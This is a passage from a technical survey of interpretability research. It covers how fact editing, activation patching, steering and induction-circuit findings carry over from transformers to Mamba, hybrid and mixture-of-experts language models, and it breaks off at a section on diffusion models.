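$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}k_*}, \qquad (W+\Delta)k_* = v_*$$

$\Delta$ is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column multiplied by a row. For any other key $k$, the output changes in proportion to $u^{\top}k$, so ROME uses a vector $u$ that makes this product small for typical keys.

In a transformer, $W$ is the second matrix of an MLP. Mamba has no separate MLPs, so Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, first used activation patching to find where the model recalls facts. For example, they ran Mamba-2.8B on "Michael Jordan professionally played" and on the same prompt about Pelé. They then copied one internal vector from the first run into the second and measured how far the probability of "basketball" recovered.

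Across 400 facts, patching Mamba had strong effects at the subject's last token in the early and middle layers and at the prompt's last token in the late layers, as it does in transformers. In Pythia-2.8B, the MLPs have their effect only at the subject. The output of Mamba's recurrence mattered only at the end of the prompt, as attention does, but no component had a strong effect only at the subject, so patching found no counterpart to the MLP.

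Sen Sharma and colleagues then tried ROME on each of the three large matrices in a Mamba block. One feeds the convolution and recurrence, one produces the gate, and one writes the block's output to the residual stream. The gate seemed the natural choice because it handles each position separately, as an MLP does. They scored 2,000 edits on whether the new answer became more likely than the old one, whether it held when the prompt was reworded, and whether answers about similar subjects stayed the same.

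Edits to any of the three matrices scored well over a range of early and middle layers, but edits to the gate's matrix suddenly became less reliable in some middle layers. Edits to the output matrix worked best overall. The method carried over, but researchers relying on the analogy with the MLP would have chosen the wrong matrix. A successful edit doesn't prove that the model stores the fact in that matrix. Earlier work on transformers had found that the places identified by patching are not always the best ones to edit.

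They also tested whether a linear map plus a constant could replace the model's remaining computation from subject to answer. They estimated the map and constant from five examples for each type of fact, such as the sport a person plays. This reproduced more than half of the answers for 10 of 26 types in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia.

Sen Sharma and colleagues suspect that these similarities come from the task. A model that reads from left to right can't recognise a subject until it reaches the subject's last token, so that is a useful point at which to recall facts about it. They expect future models that read this way to recall facts there too. This would explain why the location of recall carried over better than the roles of individual components, though two models are too few to establish this.

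### Mamba's recurrence as a kind of attention

Researchers can use attention knockout on Mamba because its unrolled recurrence has a coefficient for each pair of positions. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, worked out what this coefficient consists of. It contains a product of the matrices that control how much of the state survives each step, and in Mamba each of these is $\exp(\Delta_k A)$. The step size $\Delta_k$ is a positive number computed from token $k$, and $A$ is a diagonal matrix of fixed negative numbers. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the coefficient that links an earlier position $j$ to a later position $i$ is

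$$M_{i,j} = Q_i\,H_{i,j}\,K_j, \qquad Q_i = C_i, \qquad H_{i,j} = \exp\Big(A\sum_{k=j+1}^{i}\Delta_k\Big), \qquad K_j = \Delta_j B_j$$

$Q_i$ acts as a query and $K_j$ as a key. $H_{i,j}$, which has no counterpart in ordinary attention, weakens the link between them according to the tokens that have arrived since $j$. For a state entry with $A = -1$, ten tokens with a step size of 0.1 each leave $e^{-1}$, or 37 per cent, of the original contribution, while a single token with a step size of 3 leaves 5 per cent. In a transformer, later tokens can reduce an earlier token's weight only by taking a share of the softmax weights, which sum to one.

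The formula produces many more matrices per layer than a transformer has. A layer in one small vision Mamba has 384 channels, each with its own matrix of coefficients, while a comparable transformer layer has 3 heads. Ali and colleagues averaged over the channels to map which parts of an image influenced the model's answer, and these maps did about as well as similar ones for transformers. The formula describes only the recurrence, not the gate or the short convolution that comes before the recurrence.

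### Two ways to cut a connection

The convolution makes knockout difficult in Mamba. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried subtracting one token's contribution to another, but Mamba could often still use information from the blocked token. The convolution mixes that information into neighbouring positions, and it can still reach the later token through them. They instead used a blunter method, replacing the token's input to the convolution with an average value, which hides it from every later token in that layer.

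Endy and colleagues later cut individual links, in nine consecutive layers at a time. The clear effects they saw show that this simpler method is informative, but when they blocked the links from a subject to the last token, the few tokens after the subject could still pass on some of the subject's information. The model may therefore depend on the subject more than they measured, and finding no effect is less conclusive than finding one.

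The two methods also seem to give conflicting results for the relation words, such as "is owned by". Endy and colleagues found that Mamba, unlike GPT-2, relies on them only in later layers. But when Sen Sharma and colleagues hid the words outside the subject in Mamba's early-middle layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to half. Both results can be true, because Endy and colleagues cut only the direct path to the last token. In Mamba, information from the relation words may first go to other tokens and from there to the last one. The two models would then differ in when the information reaches the last token, and Mamba might start using the relation as early as GPT-2 does.

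The evidence that Mamba and transformers both rely on the subject is stronger. Both methods detected a critical flow of information from the subject in Mamba's later-middle layers, and Endy and colleagues found it in every size of Mamba and GPT-2 they tested, as well as in Llama 3 and Mistral.

GPT-2's reliance on the first token also appeared in nearly all of the Llama 3 and Mistral models. A plausible explanation is the softmax, which Mamba's recurrence doesn't have. With a softmax, an attention head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is always available. Someone who had studied only transformers could have mistaken this reliance for a general feature of language models.

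Endy and colleagues added a knockout that exploits the recurrence. The fixed numbers in $A$ determine how quickly each channel forgets, so the team compared the slowest-forgetting third of channels with the fastest. Cutting the subject's links in the slow third did nearly as much damage as cutting them in every channel, while cutting them in the fast third did almost none. The formula partly predicts this, since a channel that forgets quickly can't carry much from the subject to the end of a prompt. But the result lets researchers narrow the search by reading only the weights.

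### A steering method designed for state-space models

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, by Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, bases its method on the recurrent design rather than adopting a transformer method unchanged. The researchers looked for a layer that restricts the flow of information and chose layer 20 of the 24 in Mamba-130M. They identified directions in that layer whose activity varied strongly with the recurrence's updates, and silenced them one at a time to see how much each mattered. They then multiplied 435 of these directions by 5 and another 155 by 2. Across seven models and six benchmarks, this kind of intervention raised scores by 8.27 per cent on average.

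The researchers chose the multipliers on general text rather than the benchmarks, so they are less likely to have tuned the method to the tests. Other results make the gain harder to interpret. The 590 amplified directions are more than three quarters of the layer's 768, so they are hardly a narrow bottleneck. On the general text, multiplying by 5 raised next-token accuracy only from 47.0 to 48.5 per cent.

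One control experiment used IFEval, a test of following instructions, to compare different choices of layer and direction. The recommended choice scored 72.5 per cent, the same as the unsteered model, and the others scored lower. This supports the claim that the recommended directions are the safest to amplify, but not that amplifying them helps. Yet elsewhere the paper says Mamba gained most on IFEval, by 17.5 per cent, and gained 23.32 per cent on average. An average can't exceed the largest gain unless the two figures use different units.

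In another experiment, silencing the chosen kind of direction raised accuracy from 63.5 to 78.0 per cent. If silencing and amplifying these directions both improve the model, it is unclear what the directions do. The 8.27 per cent improvement may be real on these benchmarks, but it is weak evidence for the paper's account of how Mamba works.

The paper also compares Mamba's circuits with a transformer's and reports a functional similarity of 0.23, against an activation similarity of 0.78. These scores are weak evidence that similar activity does mostly different jobs in the two models, and so that findings from one would be hard to reuse in the other. The 0.23 figure appears in one sentence of an appendix, with no formula and no list of the circuits compared. The paper's comparison transformer, GPT-2 Small, was trained on different text, so the score would reflect more than architecture.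 The paper also lacks a baseline like the one Wang and colleagues used when they matched features between two Pythia models. Without one, nobody can tell whether 0.23 is low, because two transformers might score no higher.

### The state sink in Mamba-2

Mamba treats some tokens specially, although it does not rely on the first token as transformers do. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) uses the name "state sink" for the unusually large step sizes that Mamba computes at boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker that opens a text. As the formula for $H$ implies, a large step erases much of the old state and writes the new token in strongly. Each channel has its own step size in the first version of Mamba, while in Mamba-2 a group of channels called a head shares one.

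Researchers often locate a circuit by finding the units that respond most to something and assuming that those units carry out the computation. Jiang and Zhang tested this assumption by selecting heads in two ways. The first set contained heads whose step size rose well above normal for the opening marker but not for any of the other token types they checked. The second set contained the same number of heads, those with the highest activation. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, each set had 254 of the 5,120 heads, and only 13 heads were in both.

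They silenced each set of heads and measured, in nats, how much more the model's prediction error rose than when they silenced random sets of the same size. An increase in error of one nat means that the probability of the correct token typically falls to about 37 per cent of what it was. A negative number means that silencing the set did less harm than silencing random heads.

| Model and tokens tested | First set | Second set | First set without the shared heads | Second set without the shared heads |
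|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, just after the opening marker | +0.81 | +3.22 | −1.11 | +2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | +1.76 | +8.24 | −1.29 | +3.53 |
| 2.7B, just after the opening marker | +1.70 | +2.40 | +0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | +6.79 | +7.34 | +6.58 | +1.68 |

Both full sets of heads matter in every row, so a researcher who had used either method alone could have claimed to have found the circuit. The shared heads don't fully account for this for line breaks in the larger model, where the remaining heads in each set still matter. The evidence is weaker just after the opening marker, where the second set's effect in the larger model seems to depend on the 13 shared heads. But in every row at least one of the two sets leaves out heads that matter, and which one does so depends on the model and the task.

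Even the signal that identified the first set was a poor guide to how those heads work. Disturbing their step sizes changed the error by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing their output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads are certainly important, because the larger model failed all 30 trials of retrieving a detail from a 1,024-token text without them, and passed all 30 with them intact.

Jiang and Zhang suspect that the shared step size is responsible, because it forces one head to respond to several kinds of boundary. They report no similar problem in the first version of Mamba or in Pythia. Grouping the first version's channels at random did not reproduce Mamba-2's pattern, so coarser units alone can't be the cause, but the two versions differ in other ways too. The first version may also be partly affected, since silencing equally active channels outside its specialist set also destroyed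 its ability to retrieve the detail. Jiang and Zhang registered most of their predictions in advance, but they added the step-size comparison and the test without the shared heads later, so both are worth repeating on other models.

They recommend rechecking earlier work that located functions in Mamba, including the fact-editing study. That study used the first version of Mamba, where they found the usual approach more reliable. To check a result, they propose selecting units by a second method and silencing those that only one of the two methods picked. This took two extra runs in their experiments, and it works on any network whose units a researcher can silence.

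## How transformers and state-space models look things up in their context

A language model often has to find something earlier in its context, such as a phone number from a few paragraphs back. Transformers do this well, better than recurrent models do, and researchers know in some detail the circuit transformers use for the simplest version of the task. Several teams have looked for the same circuit in state-space models, and their work is the most detailed test so far of whether a circuit found in one architecture exists in another.

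### Induction in a transformer

Researchers usually test in-context lookup with associative recall. The model reads pairs of keys and values, then one of the keys again, and must supply the matching value. For example, after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the right answer is 3.

A transformer typically solves this with an induction head, a kind of head that Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models. The vector at the position of 3 initially contains no information about the C before it. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from the 3 to that C and copies "C" into the residual stream at the 3, so this position now holds both the value and its label. In the second layer, the induction head's query at the final C matches this label, so the head attends to the 3 and copies it into the prediction. If $x_s$ is the token at position $s$ and $t$ is the final position, the induction head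 gives a large weight $a_{t,s}$ to positions where $x_{s-1} = x_t$, and outputs $x_s$.

Recurrent layers have the same difficulty. In linear attention, the key and value that enter the state together come from the same position, so the layer cannot directly store 3 as the value for C. The model has to combine information from the two tokens first. In Mamba, this could happen in an earlier layer, as in a transformer, or in the short convolution inside each block.

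### Corrupting a key and restoring it

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, used a causal intervention to tell these possibilities apart. They trained small models of seven architectures from scratch on sequences with 32 pairs. They then changed the key in the pair that held the answer, so that "C 3" might become "B 3". The final C then had no match, and the models could no longer find the answer. Next they took the vectors entering the second layer in the run with the original key and put them into the altered run, one position at a time.

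The position that repairs the answer shows how much the first layer has done. If the value's position repairs it, the first layer has copied the key there, which is the first half of induction. If it is the final token, the first layer has retrieved the answer by itself, which Arora and colleagues call direct retrieval. If it is the key's position, the second layer does the retrieval. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that the largest models assigned to the right answer.

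| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at the key | Restored at the value | Restored at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, works like the transformer. Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena complete the retrieval in their first layer. The one exception among the smaller models was a Mamba with vectors of 32 numbers, which did the retrieval in its second layer. The other two architectures, H3 and BaseConv, hardly learned the task. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference between Based and Mamba, since both score above 90 per cent.

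### What Mamba's short convolution does

Direct retrieval only means that a single layer did the whole lookup. To find out how, Arora and colleagues shortened Mamba's convolution, which normally covers the current position and the three before it. Mamba learned the task when the convolution covered at least two positions, but failed when it covered one or was removed. They then restored vectors inside the layers, just after the convolution. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task, the first layer's convolution had moved information about the key to the next key (from C to F in "C 3 F"). The convolution apparently combines C and 3 at F, and the recurrence stores the pair for retrieval at the final C. Arora and colleagues count this as induction because the model still associates the key with its value before retrieving it, although both steps happen in one layer.

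Wang and colleagues had already found much the same circuit in Mamba-130M, which had been trained on ordinary text and not on a recall task. They gave it random tokens containing a pair, A B, and later a second A, after which it should predict B. They used path patching, which works like activation patching but lets the change spread only along chosen routes. Replacing the state of layer 17 lowered B's score by 8 to 10 points, while replacing any other layer's state never lowered it by much more than 2. The input to layer 17's recurrence mattered only at the token after B, where the convolution had brought in information from both A and B.

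Wang and colleagues call this delay the "off-by-one" motif. Mamba doesn't have to work this way. With a convolution that covers two positions, the F in "C 3 F" can't receive anything from C. Mamba still learned the task, presumably by pairing the tokens at the 3. Neither team explains why the models tend to use the later position.

### The indirect-object circuit

The delay also appears in a task with more steps. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, tested Mamba-370M on a kind of prompt for which other researchers had already worked out a circuit in GPT-2 Small. In one prompt, three friends called Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, and the text breaks off after "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The right answer is Lucas. Mamba-370M got about 96 per cent of the prompts right.

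Ensign and Garriga-Alonso adapted several tools that others had built for transformers. In one experiment they stopped every layer from passing the relevant information between tokens, then unblocked layers one at a time until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. Every set of unblocked layers included layers 39 and 15 of the model's 48. They also adapted edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection at once. Both this method and removing layers also identified layer 39 as important.

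Layer 39's convolution shifts each name one position forward before the recurrence stores it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso changed a stored name by subtracting the average vector for that name and adding the average vector for another. More than 95 per cent of the time, the model then preferred the answer that fitted the new name. Names in this layer therefore behave like directions, as features in transformers often do.

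These averages were interchangeable among the first three names in the prompt but worked much worse for the fourth and fifth, which repeat earlier names. So the model represents a repeated name differently. The convolution can't be responsible, because in this model it reaches back only two positions (its weights for the third are zero, probably because of a bug in the training code). An earlier layer must have marked the repetition, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not trace how. They found where the names come together and that layer 39 outputs the answer only at the last token. They did not find how the model rules out Isaac and Lauren, which is the most interesting part of the comparison with GPT-2.

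### Gather-and-aggregate heads in large models

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied much larger models and concluded that transformers and state-space models share a mechanism. They compared the transformer Llama-3.1-8B with Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses the first version of Mamba, and Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama. The main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. A model has to answer with a letter, so it has to identify the right answer and also look up the letter in front of it.

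Bick and colleagues removed Llama's layers one at a time, starting from the end. Its scores on tests of knowledge fell steadily, but its MMLU score barely changed until they removed one particular layer, and then it collapsed. They kept the smallest version that still did well on MMLU, which had about 4 billion parameters, and found that its MMLU score depended on two attention heads in neighbouring layers.

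| Heads kept in the last two layers | MMLU, per cent | Tests of knowledge, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 66.3 | 39.1 |
| Only the later head | 24.4 | 39.2 |
| Only the earlier head | 25.6 | 39.2 |
| Neither | 25.6 | 39.2 |

Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The earlier head, called a gather head, collects the contents of each answer option at the line break that ends it. The later head, called an aggregate head, attends from the end of the prompt to these line breaks and retrieves the letter from the correct one. Bick and colleagues knew what to look for because researchers had already described a similar pair of heads in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter transformer.

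The collapse after losing one head is so complete partly because they had already removed everything that might have compensated. In the full Llama, removing the gather head lowered accuracy on a list of 20 keys and values from 85.6 per cent to 76, and removing the aggregate head instead lowered it to 62.

Both state-space models showed the same sudden drop on MMLU as layers were removed. A head in these models is a channel or group of channels in the recurrence, which researchers can treat as a kind of attention. Bick and colleagues restricted the important heads so that gather heads could move information only within an answer option and aggregate heads could read only the line breaks. They report that the models kept their accuracy. This is better evidence than a plot of where the heads attend, because the restrictions block other routes through those heads.

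The recurrent heads look things up less precisely. Their patterns spread onto neighbouring tokens, and the models need more of these heads. The pruned Llama kept 98 per cent of its MMLU score with one aggregate head, while Llamba needed two to keep 95 per cent and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86 per cent. Llamba is weak evidence that the two architectures converge, since it was trained to imitate Llama and has these heads in the same two layers. Falcon-Mamba is stronger evidence because its developers trained it independently.

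### Whether the two accounts conflict

Bick and colleagues suggest that the disagreement arises because Arora and colleagues trained models of up to three layers on synthetic tasks. Such models may learn mechanisms that don't appear in real language models.

Wang and colleagues' 24-layer Mamba used the convolution route even though it had learned from ordinary text rather than toy tasks, and so did Mamba-370M in the task with names. Natural training therefore doesn't remove the route. But both models were small (Falcon-Mamba is roughly 20 to 50 times as large), and the prompts were still artificial, so size or the kind of prompt could explain part of the difference.

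*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) provides separate evidence that synthetic data affects these circuits. Sabry and Belz trained transformers of up to 1 billion parameters on natural text, with or without added snippets of repeated random tokens. The snippets made induction heads more active, but removing the most active of these heads hurt performance most, relative to the starting score, in the models trained only on natural text. This supports caution about toy training in general, but it concerns how much a model relies on its induction heads, and the study included no recurrent models.

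The two accounts are also closer than they first appear. Arora and colleagues ask which part of a network brings the key and value together. Bick and colleagues ask whether a network gathers and then retrieves, and by that standard the small Mamba models also do. Mamba's convolution tends to store a key-value pair at the token after the value. In a list with one entry per line, that token is the line break, so Falcon-Mamba's gather heads may depend on its convolution. The main experiments can't show this, because they silence or restrict whole heads without testing the convolution separately. Llama also gathers at the line break, so even transformers don't always store the key at the value's position.

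Another experiment by Arora and colleagues shows that one architecture can retrieve information from its context in more than one way. In their Associative Treecall task, a grammar generates the text, and the distance between a key and its value varies, so a short convolution can't reliably pair them. Mamba learned this task even without its convolution, and its largest model gave the right answer a probability of 93.4 per cent, slightly more than Based. Restoring the vector at the value's position now repaired most of the damage, so Mamba was using two-layer induction, as a transformer does. With its convolution, Mamba mostly used direct retrieval on this task too.

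In the most controlled study of the convolution, *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (September 2026), Boesch and Wee built tiny recurrent models with about 29,000 parameters and switched one part on or off at a time while keeping the state the same size. With 32 pairs to recall, adding a short convolution raised Gated DeltaNet's accuracy from 0.52 to 0.98 and a Mamba-2 model's from 0.15 to 0.59.

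Boesch and Wee also tested an objection by Okpekpe and Orvieto, who had found that a well-chosen learning rate recovers much of Mamba's recall without the convolution. After tuning, Gated DeltaNet scored 0.87 without the convolution and almost 1 with it, but Mamba-2 never scored above 0.17 without it. So the convolution mainly makes Gated DeltaNet easier to train, but tuning could not replace it in Mamba-2. These results support Arora and colleagues on toy tasks. The disagreement about gather-and-aggregate heads and large pretrained models remains open because the experiments didn't test either.

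Some of the failures Boesch and Wee observed were due to training. They gave two-layer models four pairs, then a stretch of irrelevant tokens, then the question. The attention models always succeeded, while every recurrent model did no better than chance, even in sequences of 64 tokens. They then trained one of these recurrent models with varying gaps between the pairs and the question, and it solved the task in 7 of 10 runs. Finding no retrieval circuit in a recurrent model therefore doesn't show that the architecture can't learn one.

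### Who does the looking up in a hybrid

Hybrid models contain both attention and state-space layers, so researchers can test which kind a trained model uses for retrieval. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled attention in two RecurrentGemma models and in Jamba-Mini-1.6, and retrieval accuracy fell to zero. When they kept only 15 per cent of the attention heads, retrieval remained nearly perfect. They conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention.

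That conclusion is too strong for at least some newer hybrids. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studied Qwen3.5, which combines attention with Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0, which combines attention with Mamba-2. The models read a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and answered a question about one of them. Removing only the first recurrent layer cut accuracy to 5 per cent or less, with every attention layer intact. This suggests that attention alone is not enough for the lookup in these models, even if it is necessary.

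To find out what the recurrent layers contribute, Zeng and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B on two prompts with the same list but different questions. They copied the output of three recurrent layers at the last position of the first prompt into the second. In 99 per cent of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. These three layers, which they call the Address block, sit just before the attention layer that performs the lookup.

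The block mainly affects that attention layer's query. When Zeng and colleagues computed the query without the block, attention favoured the right entry in only about half of the prompts, but it did so every time when they computed the keys without the block. The recurrent layers therefore determine what to look for, and attention retrieves it. Zeng and colleagues point out that the gather-and-aggregate account has no direct counterpart to this step.

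The comparison of an earlier group of recurrent layers, the Encode block, to a gather head is doubtful. Replacing the block with a linear map that treats each token separately left retrieval accuracy at 100 per cent. Such a map can't bring a key and its value together, so the pairing probably happens elsewhere.

Zeng and colleagues also moved Address blocks between the two model families. They fitted linear maps to translate between the residual streams and left both models' weights unchanged. They ran two controls. In one, they replaced the block with a plain linear map, and in the other, they switched off the moved block's recurrent mixing.

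| Source of the block | Model that received it | Accuracy with no block | Best control | Accuracy with the borrowed block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite 4.0 1B | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite 4.0 1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.0 7B | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite 4.0 7B | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

For the last row, Zeng and colleagues cut off the later layers, which could otherwise have compensated, and the model scored 0.75 with its own block. The larger Granite model splits the work between two blocks with an attention layer in between, which probably explains why it transferred badly.

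A working transplant is stronger evidence of a shared computation than two features that fire together, but it shows only that one recurrent design can stand in for another on this simple task. The circuit also differed with model size. In Qwen3.5-27B, no single block could redirect the answer because the work was spread over a chain of blocks, so someone who had learned the circuit from the 9-billion-parameter model would have had to search again in the larger one.

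### The algorithm and its parts

The lookup algorithm carried over from transformers to state-space models much better than the list of components that carry it out. In most of these cases, the model first brings a key and its value together, then later uses the key in the question to retrieve the value.

| Model and task | What brings key and value together | What fetches the value |
|---|---|---|
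| Small transformer, associative recall | A head in the first layer | A head in the second layer |
| Mamba, associative recall | The short convolution, usually one token late | The recurrence in the same layer |
| Mamba without its convolution, Treecall | The first layer | The second layer |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | A gather head | An aggregate head |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B, MMLU | Recurrent gather heads | Several recurrent aggregate heads |
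| Qwen3.5-9B, list of pairs | Not yet known | Attention, with a query built by recurrent layers |

A researcher who knew about induction heads would have had a good hypothesis to test in Mamba, but would have been wrong to look for a previous-token head one layer earlier, because Mamba usually has no equivalent.

The task may also explain much of why the two architectures learn the same algorithm. A recurrent model can't go back to an earlier position, so it has to pair the tokens as it reads. A transformer could in principle find the earlier C and then step one place forward to the 3, without storing the C at the 3's position. Transformers usually learn the two-stage method anyway, which is some evidence of convergence, but a recurrent model has few other ways to do recall. Tasks with several workable algorithms would be a harder test of convergence.

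### Where a little attention helps most

Behavioural tests had already shown that state-space models are poor at retrieval, and research on transformer heads helped to locate the weakness within the network. Bick and colleagues (2025) trained Mamba-2 layers one by one to reproduce the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, then combined them without further training. The resulting model scored 64 per cent on tests of knowledge, close to Llama's 69, but only 33 per cent on MMLU, against Llama's 67.

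They then put Llama's own layers back, one at a time. Most swaps made little difference or did harm. Restoring layer 17, which contains two strong aggregate heads, raised the MMLU score to 50 per cent, and restoring just one of those heads raised it to 44 per cent.

Training produced a similar arrangement in a hybrid called Zamba2-7B. Disabling the final lookup in nine of its attention heads cut its MMLU score from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent but left its knowledge scores at about 70. Bick and colleagues recommended placing a hybrid's attention near the middle of the network, because that is where the important heads in Llama and Falcon-Mamba lay.

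Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) used this to design models in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*. They removed each of the 512 attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B in turn and measured how much worse the model became at looking up values in a synthetic list of keys and values. They kept the heads whose removal hurt performance most, replaced the rest with recurrent ones, and trained the resulting model to imitate the original. The table gives its average score on tests that rely on retrieval, as a percentage of the original model's.

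| Attention heads kept | Share of the original's retrieval score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49.2 |
| 5 | 88.3 |
| 10 | 95.0 |
| 20 | 95.8 |
| 512 | 98.2 |

On tests of knowledge, the model matched the original even with no attention heads. The new hybrids with ten heads kept 2 per cent of the total, whereas earlier hybrids made in this way kept at least 25 per cent to reach similar scores. With those ten heads, the recurrent state could also shrink to an eighth of its size with little loss, which suggests that part of a large state had been compensating for poor retrieval. The new hybrids needed between a fifth and a sixth of the memory of comparable ones.

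The synthetic list predicted well which heads mattered on realistic tests, so artificial prompts can be useful for examining a pretrained model, even if small models trained only on such prompts learn something different.

The advice to put attention in the middle of the network did not hold up as well. The 20 heads that Bick and colleagues kept in Llama-3.2-1B were spread over 11 of its 16 layers, with three in the first. Removing heads one at a time to see which ones matter worked on the new model, but putting attention only in the middle would have missed several of them.

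## Mixture-of-experts, text diffusion and genome models

Researchers who use the methods described so far usually assume that a model runs the same components on every token, writes text from left to right, and takes input that people can read. Mixture-of-experts models, which now include many large language models, run different components for different tokens. Diffusion language models fill in text in no fixed order. The genome model Evo 2 predicts one token after another, but its tokens are letters of DNA, which even biologists can't read like a sentence.

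### Patching a model that chooses its experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single large MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and the layer runs the few with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs. Barez and colleagues point out that patching an activation in one such layer can change which experts run in later layers. This makes it hard to separate the activation's own effect from the effect of running different experts.

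A two-layer model with made-up numbers shows the problem. Layer 1 writes a number $x$ to the residual stream. Layer 2 has two experts and runs only one of them. If $x$ is below 1.5, it runs expert A, which outputs $x$. Otherwise, it runs expert B, which outputs $-x$. The score for some answer is $x$ plus the expert's output, so it is $2x$ with A and 0 with B.

On the original prompt, $x = 1$, so A runs and the score is 2. When a researcher patches $x$ to 2, B runs instead and the score falls to 0, a drop of 2. If the researcher applies the same patch but forces the model to keep using A, the score rises to 4, a gain of 2. The difference between these two changes suggests that rerouting accounts for −4. But forcing the model to use B without the patch lowers the score by only 2. The effect of switching from A to B depends on whether the patch is in place, so there is no single correct way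 to divide the total change between rerouting and the patch's direct effect.

The switch also defeats a common shortcut. Running every possible patch takes too long in a large model, so researchers often predict the effects from gradients. The slope at $x = 1$ is 2, which predicts a rise of 2, as if A kept running. Following the slope all the way from 1 to 2 doesn't solve the problem. It is 2 as far as 1.5 and 0 after that, which adds up to a rise of 1, and it misses the sudden drop from 3 to 0 at the switch. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, give the general formula for a score $f(t)$ that changes as $t$ goes from 0 (no intervention) to 1 (the full intervention):

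$$f(1)-f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_j \left[f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-)\right]$$

The $\tau_j$ are the points where the model switches experts. In the example, the integral is 1 and the single jump is −3, which gives the correct total of −2.

Xu and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice in Qwen3.6 and Gemma4, which select 8 experts per layer from pools of 256 and 128 respectively. At the last position of a multiple-choice question, they swapped one active expert for an inactive one in each of two or three layers. They then measured how much the swaps changed the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. They ran each intervention twice, first letting the later layers choose their experts and then holding the original choices fixed. They also predicted each effect from first and second derivatives at five points along the path.

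| Average over 24 questions | Qwen3.6, experts free | Qwen3.6, experts fixed | Gemma4, experts free | Gemma4, experts fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the measured effect | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Error of the prediction from derivatives | 0.055 | 0.0002 | 0.122 | 0.0014 |

The predictions were almost exact when the experts were fixed, but when the experts were free to change, the average error on Qwen3.6 was about half the size of the average effect. Using 20 points instead of five barely reduced that error. At least one later layer rerouted to different experts in 91.5 per cent of the interventions on Qwen3.6 and 83.5 per cent of those on Gemma4.

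Holding the experts fixed hardly reduces the average effect of an intervention, but it can change individual effects considerably. When Xu and colleagues did this on Qwen3.6, the effect of an individual intervention changed by 0.058 on average, which is more than half the size of a typical effect. A researcher who holds the experts fixed therefore gets precise results, but for a model that behaves differently from the real one.

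Xu and colleagues also built a predictor that estimates the later switches from the router's scores and the outputs of experts the model did not select. They used it to pick the five most influential of 32 combinations of swaps in Qwen3.6, and it identified 79 per cent of them, compared with 63 per cent for derivatives alone. The predictor currently takes more computation than running the interventions, so its main value is as further evidence that switching causes the error.

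These experiments support the survey's warning but narrow it. Patching still gives the correct total effect, because the researcher runs the altered model and any rerouting happens as it normally would. Gradient shortcuts, which researchers depend on to search large models for circuits, are less reliable. Barez and colleagues add that the number of possible routes makes such searches harder. There are about 400 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 256, and the model makes a new choice in every layer.

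The mixture-of-experts design may make some other interpretability work easier. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) cites earlier observations that units in these models more often have a single meaning, and redesigns the router to favour experts with interpretable activations. *RouterInterp* (2026) presents a method for explaining the router's choices, for use alongside existing tools for attention and MLPs.

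### What to measure in a diffusion model

Nearly all language models in commercial use write from left to right, according to *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). A diffusion model instead starts with a full-length draft of blank, or masked, positions and fills it in over multiple rounds, as *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes. In each round, the model predicts a token for every masked position, keeps some predictions and masks the rest again.

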